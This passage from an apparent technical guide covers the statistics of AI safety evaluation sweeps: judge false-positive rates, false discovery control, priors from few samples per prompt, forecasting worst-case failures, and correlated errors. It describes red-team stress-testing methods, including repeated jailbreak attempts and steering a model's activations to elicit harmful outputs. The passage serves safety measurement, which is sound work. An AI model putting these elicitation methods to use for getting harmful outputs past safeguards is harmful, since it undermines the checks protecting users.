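The judge flagged 1,190 of the 500,000 outputs in the sweep, a rate of 0.238%, which the correction reduces to 0.048%. If f were 0.238% instead of 0.2%, the corrected rate would be zero.

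*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

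Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the correction for often giving negative estimates and for treating the error rates as known. Applying it site by site makes negative estimates much more common. A site with no flags in 50 outputs gets an estimated unsafe rate of −0.25%, and the example has almost 9,000 such sites. It is better to leave the counts uncorrected and include f in the null distribution, as the two-groups model and BH do.

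### Three null hypotheses

The simplest null hypothesis is that the model never fails at the site, so every flag there is a judge error and the flag rate is f. This null suits severe harms, where any real failure matters.

For milder harms, an evaluator may care only about sites where more than some tolerance, such as 1%, of outputs are unsafe. The flag rate at that tolerance is f + (r − f) × 1%, or about 1.0% in the example with a recall of 80%. A site at the tolerance averages 0.5 flags, five times as many as before, so five flags are now about as strong evidence as three were. Very few unsafe sites in the example have five flags, and BH at 5% would list nothing in more than half of sweeps.

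*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold but reverses the null hypothesis, which becomes that a model's failure rate is at or above the tolerance. Rejecting it certifies the model as safe, so the test limits false reassurance. A sweep limits false alarms instead, so a site it leaves off its list has not been certified as safe.

The third option is to test whether the model fails more often than a reference model, such as the previous version. *SafeStart* (2026) does this to check whether a language model becomes less safe when it runs with fewer of its specialised sub-networks. It compares the two versions on the same prompts with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where their labels differ. If the judge makes the same mistake on both versions, the result isn't affected, so the evaluator doesn't need to know f.

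However, this comparison needs far more data at each site:

| Null hypothesis | Highest flag rate at a null site | p-value for three flags in 50 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model never fails here | 0.2% | 0.00015 |
| It fails in at most 1% of outputs | 1.0% | 0.014 |
| It is no worse than a reference model, which had no flags in 50 outputs | Unknown, but the same for both | 0.125 |

The last p-value is 1/8 because, if the models are equally safe, each of the three flags is equally likely to come from either one. If the reference model had produced 500 outputs, still with no flags, the p-value would be 0.00075. A comparison with the old version also misses any problem the old version already had. This comparison makes sense for checking an update, but a first sweep for severe harms should use the zero-rate null and a well-measured f.

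### Why false positives matter more than misses

When harm is rare, f has much more influence than recall. The relative error in a measured rate is

f/u − (1 − r + f).

Misses can at worst hide all the real failures, but f/u grows without limit as u falls. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a language model to label a random sample of content every day and estimate the share of views that go to policy-violating content. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% gives an estimate of 0.19%, nearly double. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a set level.

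Their rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example it is 84%. (Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so the case for the rule rests on the algebra.)

Errors in f do even more damage to a list of sites. Suppose f rises from 0.2% to 0.4% and the evaluator doesn't notice, perhaps because a provider has updated the model behind the judge:

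| Sites with three or more flags | f = 0.2% | f = 0.4%, but the evaluator assumes 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sites | 32 | 32 |
| Null sites | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| True FDR | 4.5% | 26% |
| FDR that BH's formula estimates | 4.6% | 3.5% |

A null site needs three judge errors to get onto the list. The chance of three errors rises roughly with the cube of f, so doubling f produces more than seven times as many false discoveries. Yet the estimated FDR falls, because the formula counts the extra flags as extra discoveries. The lfdr is wrong in the same way. It would be about 24% for sites with two flags, although 86% of those sites are null.

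The evaluator could detect this from the counts. In a Poisson distribution, the probability of one flag divided by the probability of none equals the mean. With f at 0.2%, the sweep has 923 sites with one flag and 8,971 with none, a ratio of 0.103, which implies a rate of 0.206%. With f at 0.4%, the ratio is 0.203 and the implied rate is 0.406%. This is a simple form of empirical null, and it is accurate here because nearly all the sites are null and share one error rate. But it can't separate judge errors from real failures that occur at a low rate at every site. If the model failed in 0.2% of outputs everywhere, the method would treat those failures as part of the null.

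### What an absence of flags means

Recall matters more when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with a full human review of transcripts from an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch, the automated check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

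When the judge flags no outputs, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero flag rate can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right when recall is unknown and could be close to zero. If the evaluator has measured recall, the true rate does have an upper limit, but it can be very loose. A site with no flags in 50 outputs has a flag rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Its true unsafe rate could then be as high as 7.3% if recall is 80%, or 29% if recall is 20%.

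The study is weaker evidence about how well language-model judges notice problems. The check that passed every conversation ignored the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those conversations counted as a failure. The results from the two batches also can't be combined into one recall figure, because the first batch counted recurring problems and the second counted single defects. A safety team should still test its whole pipeline with known unsafe outputs, because it will see zero flags both when the model is safe and when the judge is disconnected from the pipeline.

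### How often judges are wrong

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight common evaluators on the same 2,080 responses, from two language models under two kinds of attack. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses to one attack by hand and judged 48 of them harmful. The error counts imply these rates:

| Evaluator | False-positive rate | Recall |
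|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.6% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.8% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 1.2% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no criteria | 1.6% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, with criteria | 2.4% | 85% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 2.7% | 85% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.5% | 27% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate is three times the 0.2% in the worked example. At 0.6%, about 36 null sites would have three or more flags, so more than half of the listed sites would be false discoveries. These rates are rough, since the 0.6% is based on only six errors in 992 responses. They also come from deliberate attacks on older models. False-positive rates can be much higher in other settings. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language-model judges on conversations with AI companions and found rates from 3% to 90%.

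Some of these apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. Asked for a fake news story, one model wrote an absurd tale about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Whether that site is a false discovery depends on how the evaluator defines "unsafe", and the evaluator should settle that definition before anyone measures f. Wan and colleagues found that only five of 76 papers on attacking language models developed their own definition of harm.

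Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In the study by Caldwell and colleagues, all five annotators agreed on only 68 of 100 runs.

### Measuring the null directly

The obvious way to measure f is to have people label a random sample of outputs and count how many of the safe ones the judge flagged. When f is near 0.1%, this takes a very large sample. If the judge makes exactly the expected number of errors, the 95% intervals are:

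| Labelled safe outputs | Judge errors | 95% interval for f |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The judge in the worked example would make about six errors on 3,000 safe outputs, which gives an interval of 0.07% to 0.44% for its false positive rate. The true FDR of the three-flag list could then be anywhere from under 1% to about 31%.

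Formal corrections still need human labels. Feng and colleagues estimate f and r from a small human-labelled set and widen the margin of their test to allow for the uncertainty. They prove that, with enough judge-labelled data, a test with estimated error rates is always less powerful than one with known rates. Their main simulation uses 100 human labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%. If f is 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that the judge makes no errors on 100 safe outputs, and the method would then estimate f as zero and add no margin for it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may fail for rare events and suggest exact binomial limits instead.

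*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the labelling between safe and unsafe outputs. For the overall unsafe rate in the worked example, its variance formula implies labelling about 230 safe outputs for every unsafe one. The labelled set can have a different mix from the sweep, as long as f and r are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore add known unsafe outputs to measure recall. Finding missed ones in the sweep would be very slow, since only about one unflagged output in 10,000 is unsafe.

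Once the sweep is finished, checking a random sample of flags measures f with far fewer human labels. Nearly all of the half a million outputs the judge has sorted are safe, so f is almost exactly the share of outputs with a flag multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. If a person reads 200 randomly chosen flags and finds that 166 are wrong, f is about 0.238% × 0.83 = 0.198%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.18% to 0.22%. Getting the same precision from randomly chosen safe outputs would take about a quarter of a million labels.

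Control prompts avoid most of the human labelling. The evaluator writes a harmless counterpart to each prompt, draws 50 outputs and runs the same judge. Nearly all the flags are then errors, so the counts across the controls estimate the whole null distribution, not just its average. *Detection of neutralising antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 to determine population exposure* used a similar control, 100 blood samples from before the pandemic. None tested positive, but the false-positive rate could still have been as high as 1.9%. The researchers had also set the threshold at the highest reading among those samples, which guaranteed that none would test positive. A team that tunes its judge on its control prompts would make the same mistake.

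Controls also have to resemble the real prompts. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a request filter that, with one model, wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless legal questions but 12% of harmless security questions. Matching the topic may not be enough, because a model usually answers a harmless prompt and refuses a harmful one. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate on safe answers to risky questions differs from the rate of excessive refusals on harmless ones. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that humans had labeled harmless, and 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Harmless controls would rarely produce such refusals, so it would help to also run the real prompts through a model that reliably refuses them.

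A second judge can remove many false flags, but it can't replace labels. If its errors were as rare as the first judge's and independent of them, rechecking the 990 or so false flags in the example would leave about two. If it repeated a third of the first judge's errors, about 330 would remain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the accuracy of panels of copies of one judge typically differed by 8 or 9 percentage points from the accuracy expected if their errors were independent. Allowing for correlated errors cut the gap to under one point.

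Agreement between two judges isn't enough to determine their error rates. Their labels on one set of outputs provide three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the unsafe rate and each judge's recall and false-positive rate. *Estimating the number of probable new SARS-CoV-2 infections among tested subjects* addresses the same problem for two medical tests by assuming that one never gives a false positive and taking prior estimates of the other error rates from earlier studies.

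### Judges whose errors differ from site to site

Even when the average f is accurate, the list can contain many false discoveries. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of outputs at 95% of the null sites and 2.1% at the other 5%, perhaps because those prompts mention weapons. The average is still 0.2%, but about 45 null sites now have three or more flags, compared with 1.5 before, and the true FDR rises from 4.5% to 58%. The two-groups model can allow for this variation, but not if f₀ is a Poisson distribution with the average rate, because that leaves out the null sites with high error rates.

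This kind of error is likely in practice because topics affect judges' labels. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge labeled 43 of the 314 safe responses unsafe, often because of surface features of the topic, and missed only three of the 186 unsafe ones. Similar prompts can share such an error, and the error rate can differ between categories.

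Taking f from another study also adds uncertainty. In a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive, and the researchers' interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened it to 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) uses a hierarchical model to estimate that variation. A safety team that takes f from a judge's published benchmark should likewise allow for f to differ in its own tests.

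Several methods let judge errors vary within one evaluation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can use separate error rates for different groups of outputs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collects ten ratings of each item and models the correlation between them with a beta-binomial distribution, which has more variance than a binomial. A sweep could model flag counts at null sites with the same distribution, fitted to the counts from matched controls.

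No such model can show whether a particular site with three flags is unsafe or just hard to judge, so someone still has to read the outputs. In the example with uneven errors, the list would have about 77 sites with roughly 270 flagged outputs, which would take about nine hours to read at two minutes per output.

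## What a few samples per site can and cannot show

Pooled methods use many sites to make up for having few outputs at each one. This works only if the prior can be estimated from the counts. With very few outputs per site, that may not be possible, no matter how many sites the sweep has.

Suppose an evaluator draws one output at each of 10,000 sites, and the judge flags 100 of the outputs. Every site might have a flag rate of 1%, or 1% of the sites might get a flag every time and the rest never. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but a flagged site is like every other site in the first case and always fails in the second. A second output at each site would distinguish the two. If every site had a flag rate of 1%, about one site would have two flags and about 198 would have one. If 1% of the sites always failed, 100 sites would have two flags and none would have one.

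### How much of the prior the counts reveal

The probability of x flags in n outputs is the average, over the prior, of

C(n, x) θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x outputs from n. Multiplied out, this expression has no power of θ higher than θⁿ. The distribution of counts therefore depends only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, which are the first n moments of the prior. Two priors that share those moments produce the same counts even with unlimited sites, a result that Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, credit to a 1963 paper by Teicher.

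The second moment is the probability that two outputs from the same site are both flagged. It was 1 in 10,000 in the first case above and 1 in 100 in the second, so two outputs per site were enough to tell the cases apart.

In the worked example, the smooth Gamma prior from the earlier sections has almost exactly the same mean and variance as the true two-groups prior, so two outputs per site would not reveal its poor fit, however many sites were tested. Three outputs per site could reveal it in principle, but the judge would flag all three at only about 6.5 sites in 10 million under the true prior and 2.9 in 10 million under the smooth one. With 50 outputs per site, the number of sites with two flags is enough to reveal the poor fit.

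Published results sometimes omit the repeated flags needed for this kind of check. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1960s, when F. M. Lord wanted to estimate how ability varied among many people who had each answered only a few questions. Later work measures the error in an estimated prior by how far, on average, its rates would have to move to match the true prior. If the evaluator uses the raw rates x/n as the prior, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) instead estimates the first n moments of the prior and finds a set of rates that matches them,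 which gives an error proportional to 1/n.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that maximum likelihood does as well as moment matching when n, the number of samples per site, is small compared with the logarithm of the number of sites. It still works for larger n, where the higher moments are too noisy to match. They note that many different priors can fit the counts equally well.

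With n outputs per site, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n) for every possible prior, even with unlimited sites. For 50 outputs per site, that limit is 0.5 percentage points, about twice the average flag rate in the worked example. Estimating zero for every site would give a smaller error, so the general guarantee is of no use in a search for rare failures. Real sweeps should do better, because the worst case allows flag rates anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the evaluator knew that no flag rate was above 10%, the ambiguity left by matching moments would be a tenth as large.

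Adding sites reduces the worst-case error very slowly. For a sweep the size of the example, Vinayak and colleagues' lower limit on this error is proportional to 1/√(n log N). Collecting four times as many outputs per site would halve the limit. Halving it by adding sites alone would require going from 10,000 sites to 10¹⁶.

### What an assumed shape adds

Two outputs per site are enough to fit a Beta prior, which has two unknown parameters. They are also enough to fit the two-groups model if the evaluator knows the null flag rate, since the only unknowns are then the share of unsafe sites and their flag rate. Either model gives a single answer because it assumes a shape for the distribution of flag rates across sites, while the counts alone are consistent with many distributions. Two outputs per site provide only the first two moments of that distribution, and the fit uses both, so the counts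 cannot also test the assumed shape.

Even 50 outputs leave a lot untested. Suppose that 300 of the 9,900 null sites in the worked example really have a mild problem, with a flag rate of 0.6%, and that the judge's error rate is 0.19% instead of 0.2%. The expected counts barely change:

| Flags at the site | 100 unsafe sites | 100 unsafe sites and 300 mild ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,971 | 8,977 |
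| 1 | 923 | 913 |
| 2 | 72 | 75 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| 4 or more | 14.3 | 14.4 |

Chance alone moves the number of one-flag sites by about 30 and the number of two-flag sites by about eight. The evaluator would need at least 250,000 sites to tell the two columns apart reliably. The list of sites with three or more flags would be nearly the same in both cases, so a team that only wants a list can ignore the difference. But the difference matters for reporting how many sites have a problem, which is 100 in one case and 400 in the other.

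The share of sites above a tolerance is especially hard to estimate when many sites are close to it. Ye and Bickel give an extreme example in which every site has a rate just above one half. About half of the raw rates then fall below the true rate, no matter how many outputs each site has.

### More sites or more outputs

Suppose the evaluator can sample half a million outputs and write as many prompts as needed, 1% of them unsafe. The table compares ways of dividing the outputs among prompts. It uses the flag rates of 0.2% and 4% from the worked example, and a site is listed if its lfdr is at most 0.20. For the last column, we assume the evaluator knows both flag rates.

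| Sites × outputs per site | Unsafe sites in the sweep | Unsafe sites listed | Standard error of the estimated 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 × 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.18 points |
| 50,000 × 10 | 500 | 4 | 0.16 points |
| 10,000 × 50 | 100 | 32 | 0.15 points |
| 2,500 × 200 | 25 | 23 | 0.21 points |
| 500 × 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.44 points |

With one output per site, the evaluator can estimate the share of unsafe sites almost as well as with 50, but can't identify any of them. Even a flagged site has an 83% chance of being null. With 1,000 outputs per site, the evaluator can classify every site confidently, but learns little about the population from only 500 sites. The last column makes the first row look better than it should, because one output per site can't test the assumed flag rates.

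If the number of outputs per site stays the same, adding sites makes the estimated prior more precise but soon stops improving the judgment about any one site. In the example, a site with two flags would have a 62% chance of being null even if the prior were known exactly. Only more outputs from that site can change this probability, and a two-stage sweep is the most efficient way to collect them.

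### Sites with no flags

Almost 9,000 sites in the worked example have no flags. By itself, a site's clean record over 50 outputs is weak evidence that its flag rate is low. After n outputs with no flags, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the flag rate at about 3/n, because a site with that rate would have only a 5% chance of producing no flags. For 50 outputs the limit is about 6%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean outputs per site, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 per site, or 30 million for the whole sweep.

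Another way to judge a clean record is to ask how far it should shift the evaluator's beliefs. Kaur compares a worrying harm rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. A run of n prompts with no harmful outputs has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the first and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second. The clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by the ratio of the two:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

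AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 0.1% and the acceptable one is 0.05%, a clean run on all 520 multiplies the odds by 0.77. An evaluator who began with the two rates equally likely would still give the worrying one a 44% chance. To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, the evaluator needs about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) prompts. With the acceptable rate at half the worrying one, Kaur gets these numbers:

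| Worrying rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%. Rescoring the same outputs can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no new information about the model.

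One harmful output in the 520 would multiply the odds by 1.54, a bigger shift than the clean run produces. Kaur calculates that a clean run becomes the stronger evidence once the worrying rate is above about 0.13%. At 1%, the clean run is 1.4 times as strong evidence as one harmful output, but both results then favour the acceptable rate, because a site with the worrying rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average.

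These calculations assume a perfect judge. The judge in the worked example would wrongly flag about one in 520 safe outputs, so a single flag would be much weaker evidence.

Clean sites in the example are more informative than clean AdvBench runs because unsafe sites are flagged 20 times as often as null ones. Fifty clean outputs multiply the odds that a site is unsafe by 0.15, which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.15%. That probability is low mostly because the prior was already 1%. If unsafe sites had a flag rate of only 0.4%, fifty clean outputs would multiply the odds by 0.90, and halving the odds would take about 350.

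A better test can be more informative than additional samples. Kaur gives the invented example of a red-team campaign, in which testers actively search for failures, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would be as reassuring as about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe output, if the worrying rate is 0.1%. To know the campaign's success rates, the team would have to try it on models already known to be unsafe or safe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing this.

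### Forecasting the worst cases

Developers can sometimes estimate the total risk even when they can't tell which sites are unsafe. In the worked example, the list misses two thirds of the unsafe sites, but the sweep measures the average flag rate to within about 7% of its value. Forecasts of the worst sites in a much larger deployment need stronger assumptions.

Jones and colleagues make such forecasts from the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of a million queries, they extend the line to the score that one query in a million should exceed.

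The main tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model without sampling. Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries, made from at most 1,000 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller test that estimated p by repeated sampling, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

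This method is unreliable when counts are small, because the highest raw rates are partly luck. In the worked example, the top ten sites would typically have four to six flags each, or raw rates of 8% to 12%. Extending a line through those ten points would give a predicted flag rate of about 25% to 30% for the worst of a million similar sites, although no site in the example has a true rate above 4%. An evaluator should draw fresh outputs at the top sites before fitting the line.

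Forecasts can also be too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the same method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The score was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum trace forecast errors to three sources: noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the evaluation set. With ten points, noise usually raises the forecast, while missing kinds of input lower it. No forecaster can correct for the missing inputs if the common ones carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst cases become predictable, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

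### Risk under repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can ask again, so a developer may want to know what share of harmful requests would succeed at least once in many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates vary between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. After M attempts, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately

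1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] M^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α describes how many requests have success rates near zero, and it controls how fast the risk grows.

They fitted the model to 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts. A version of the formula that starts from the observed share after 100 attempts was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Predictions from each request's raw success rate were off by 12.04 points, largely because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero and is predicted never to succeed.

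The forecast depends on the part of the prior that is hardest to estimate from short runs. In the worked example, the smooth Gamma prior predicts that 54% of sites would have at least one flag after 1,000 outputs, but the true figure is 87%. The prediction is too low because the prior puts many sites' flag rates much closer to zero, when even null sites have a rate of 0.2%. Nearly all of the flagged sites would be null, so judge errors matter even more here than in a sweep.

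### Measuring very low rates directly

Some methods make rare outputs more common and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw outputs from the altered model, and weight each harmful output by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

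If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful output, that output counts as one thousandth of a failure. The average weight over all the draws, with safe outputs counting as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's flag rate. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. With 500 outputs, it could estimate rates of about one in 10,000, while plain sampling with as many outputs would usually find no failures.

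The method needs access to the model's weights, and 10,000 plain samples can't confirm the lowest estimates. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, but one of 25 ordinary rewordings had an estimated rate of 0.15%. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude, so a clean result for one prompt is weak evidence about other ways of asking the same thing.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst rate among unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random between the evaluation and test sets, so most test queries probably had similar rewordings in the evaluation set. This made the task easier than forecasting for a new population of users.

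An evaluator can also blend an altered model's next-word scores with those of the original. The evaluator measures the rate of harmful answers at several blends where such answers are common, then extends the trend to the original model. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the rate follows a roughly straight line. The method can separate requests that the model answers at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answers, as well as plain sampling does with up to 30 times as many outputs. This result measures how well the method ranks requests, so the estimated rates could still be wrong. The trend would also miss any failures that occur in the original model but not in the altered one.

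Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid needing an altered model by repeatedly cutting an output at some point and regenerating the rest. They are more likely to keep a change if it makes the output more extreme, and they then reweight the results. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, looking for unusually hard-to-read text.

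When a rare event depends on the prompt, an evaluator can estimate its probability in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score outputs by severity, keep the prompts with the worst scores and search near them for worse ones. If the evaluator keeps the worst 10% at each of three stages, and 20% of the final group meet the definition of failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 model calls to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers. The search needs a graded score because a yes-or-no flag can't show which of the prompts that haven't failed are closer to failing. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so they warn against reading the results as rates for real users.

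### Checking claims about the tail

Many of these forecasts depend on the shape of the tail, which is hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether four language models differed in tail shape when they continued prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark. It measured tail shape with the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for a tail with an upper limit. Before the main runs, Zhou set rules for sample size, goodness of fit, stability across thresholds and the smallest difference worth reporting. Two models also had to have similar average toxicity, and similar averages in the worst 10% of outputs, to be compared.

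These rules caught three false leads:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
- The toxicity classifier's scores piled up near their maximum of 1, which made the tails look heavy. After a log-odds transformation, the tail indices were close to zero.
- Two models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but the estimates changed too much at nearby thresholds to be trusted.

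None of the six pairs of models met all the requirements. This is weak evidence that tail shapes are the same, because only one pair was similar enough to compare. The procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10, the smallest that Zhou considered worth reporting, less than half the time.

The sample-size calculation is more widely useful. The standard error of a tail index is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where ξ is the index and k is the number of results above the threshold. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models takes about 1,570 results above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts per model if 5% of results exceed the threshold.

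Jones and colleagues forecast from only ten results. They don't estimate a tail index, because fitting a straight line on their scale assumes an index of zero. With k = 10, the standard error of an estimated index would be about 0.3, so ten results could not reveal a moderately heavier tail. The evaluator would have to test the assumption on a larger set of queries, and even then the forecast would extend well beyond the range tested.

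## How correlation between sites changes the results

The calculations so far assume that the flag count at each site is independent of the counts at other sites. This assumption often fails for real prompt sets. A single mistake can affect many sites if a team generates 20 rewordings of one request, sends every output to the same judge, or measures that judge's error rate only once.

### Shared errors and shared failures

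A model tends to give similar outputs for paraphrases of one template, so if the judge wrongly flags a harmless phrase at one paraphrase, it may do so at all of them. A judge can also misjudge outputs on a whole topic, such as chemistry, whichever template the prompt came from. Errors at the affected sites are then more common as well as correlated, so the assumed null distribution is wrong there. If all the sites share a calibration set and its labelled outputs happen to contain too few judge errors, the estimated error rate is too low and every p-value in the sweep is too small.

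Sites can also resemble each other because the model really fails at all of them, and this similarity makes pooling useful. Suppose the paraphrases of a template are either all unsafe or all null, and two of them have two flags each. If the noise is independent, each count multiplies the odds that the template is unsafe by 60, so the chance that it is null falls from 62% after the first count to 2.7% after the second. If the second count just copies the first, the chance stays at 62%. The flags look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the outputs or know how the prompts were made to tell which case applies.

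### A sweep built from templates

Suppose the 10,000 sites in the worked example are 500 templates with 20 paraphrases each. Five templates are unsafe throughout, which gives the usual 100 unsafe sites, and the other 495 are null. Judge errors are fully shared within a template, so all 20 paraphrases of a null template have the same number of flags. Real failures still occur independently. The evaluator lists every site with three or more flags:

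| | Independent errors | Errors shared within templates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false discoveries | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sweeps with no false discoveries | 22% | 93% |
| Sweeps with 20 or more | almost none | 7% |
| FDR | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Sweeps with an FDP above 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Typical FDP in those sweeps | 12% | 38% |

A null template has a 0.0155% chance of three or more flags, so the expected number reaching that count among the 495 is about 0.077. Each template that reaches it adds 20 false discoveries to a list with about 32 unsafe sites. The expected number of false discoveries is the same as before, but they now occur in groups of 20.

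The FDR even improves, because it averages the 7% of sweeps that have a bad list with the 93% that have a perfect one. The chance of an FDP above 10% is 7% in both columns, so limiting that chance doesn't reveal the problem either. The evaluator would have to check the chance of an FDP above 30% to see the difference.

A block of false discoveries also makes BH more lenient when it should be stricter. In about a third of sweeps without false discoveries, too few sites have three or more flags for BH to include those with exactly three, so it lists only sites with four or more. A block of 20 false discoveries raises the number of sites with three or more flags to about 52, easily enough for BH to list them all.

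Full sharing is an extreme case, and an evaluator who saw 20 paraphrases with identical counts would probably suspect an error. Partial sharing would produce smaller blocks that are harder to notice.

### Why the average barely moves

The same pattern appears in genetics, where genes act together. Efron simulated 3,000 z-values, which are test scores that follow a standard normal distribution when there is no effect. Of these, 2,700 were null and correlated about as strongly as in a breast cancer study. Over 1,000 runs of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) with a 10% target, the false discovery proportion (FDP) averaged 9.1%. But it averaged 3% in the 5% of runs with the narrowest histograms of z-values, and 29% in the 5% with the widest.

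An exact formula explains why the average is so stable. As Sun (2026) shows in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, the FDP of a BH list is

FDP = q × π₀ × L,

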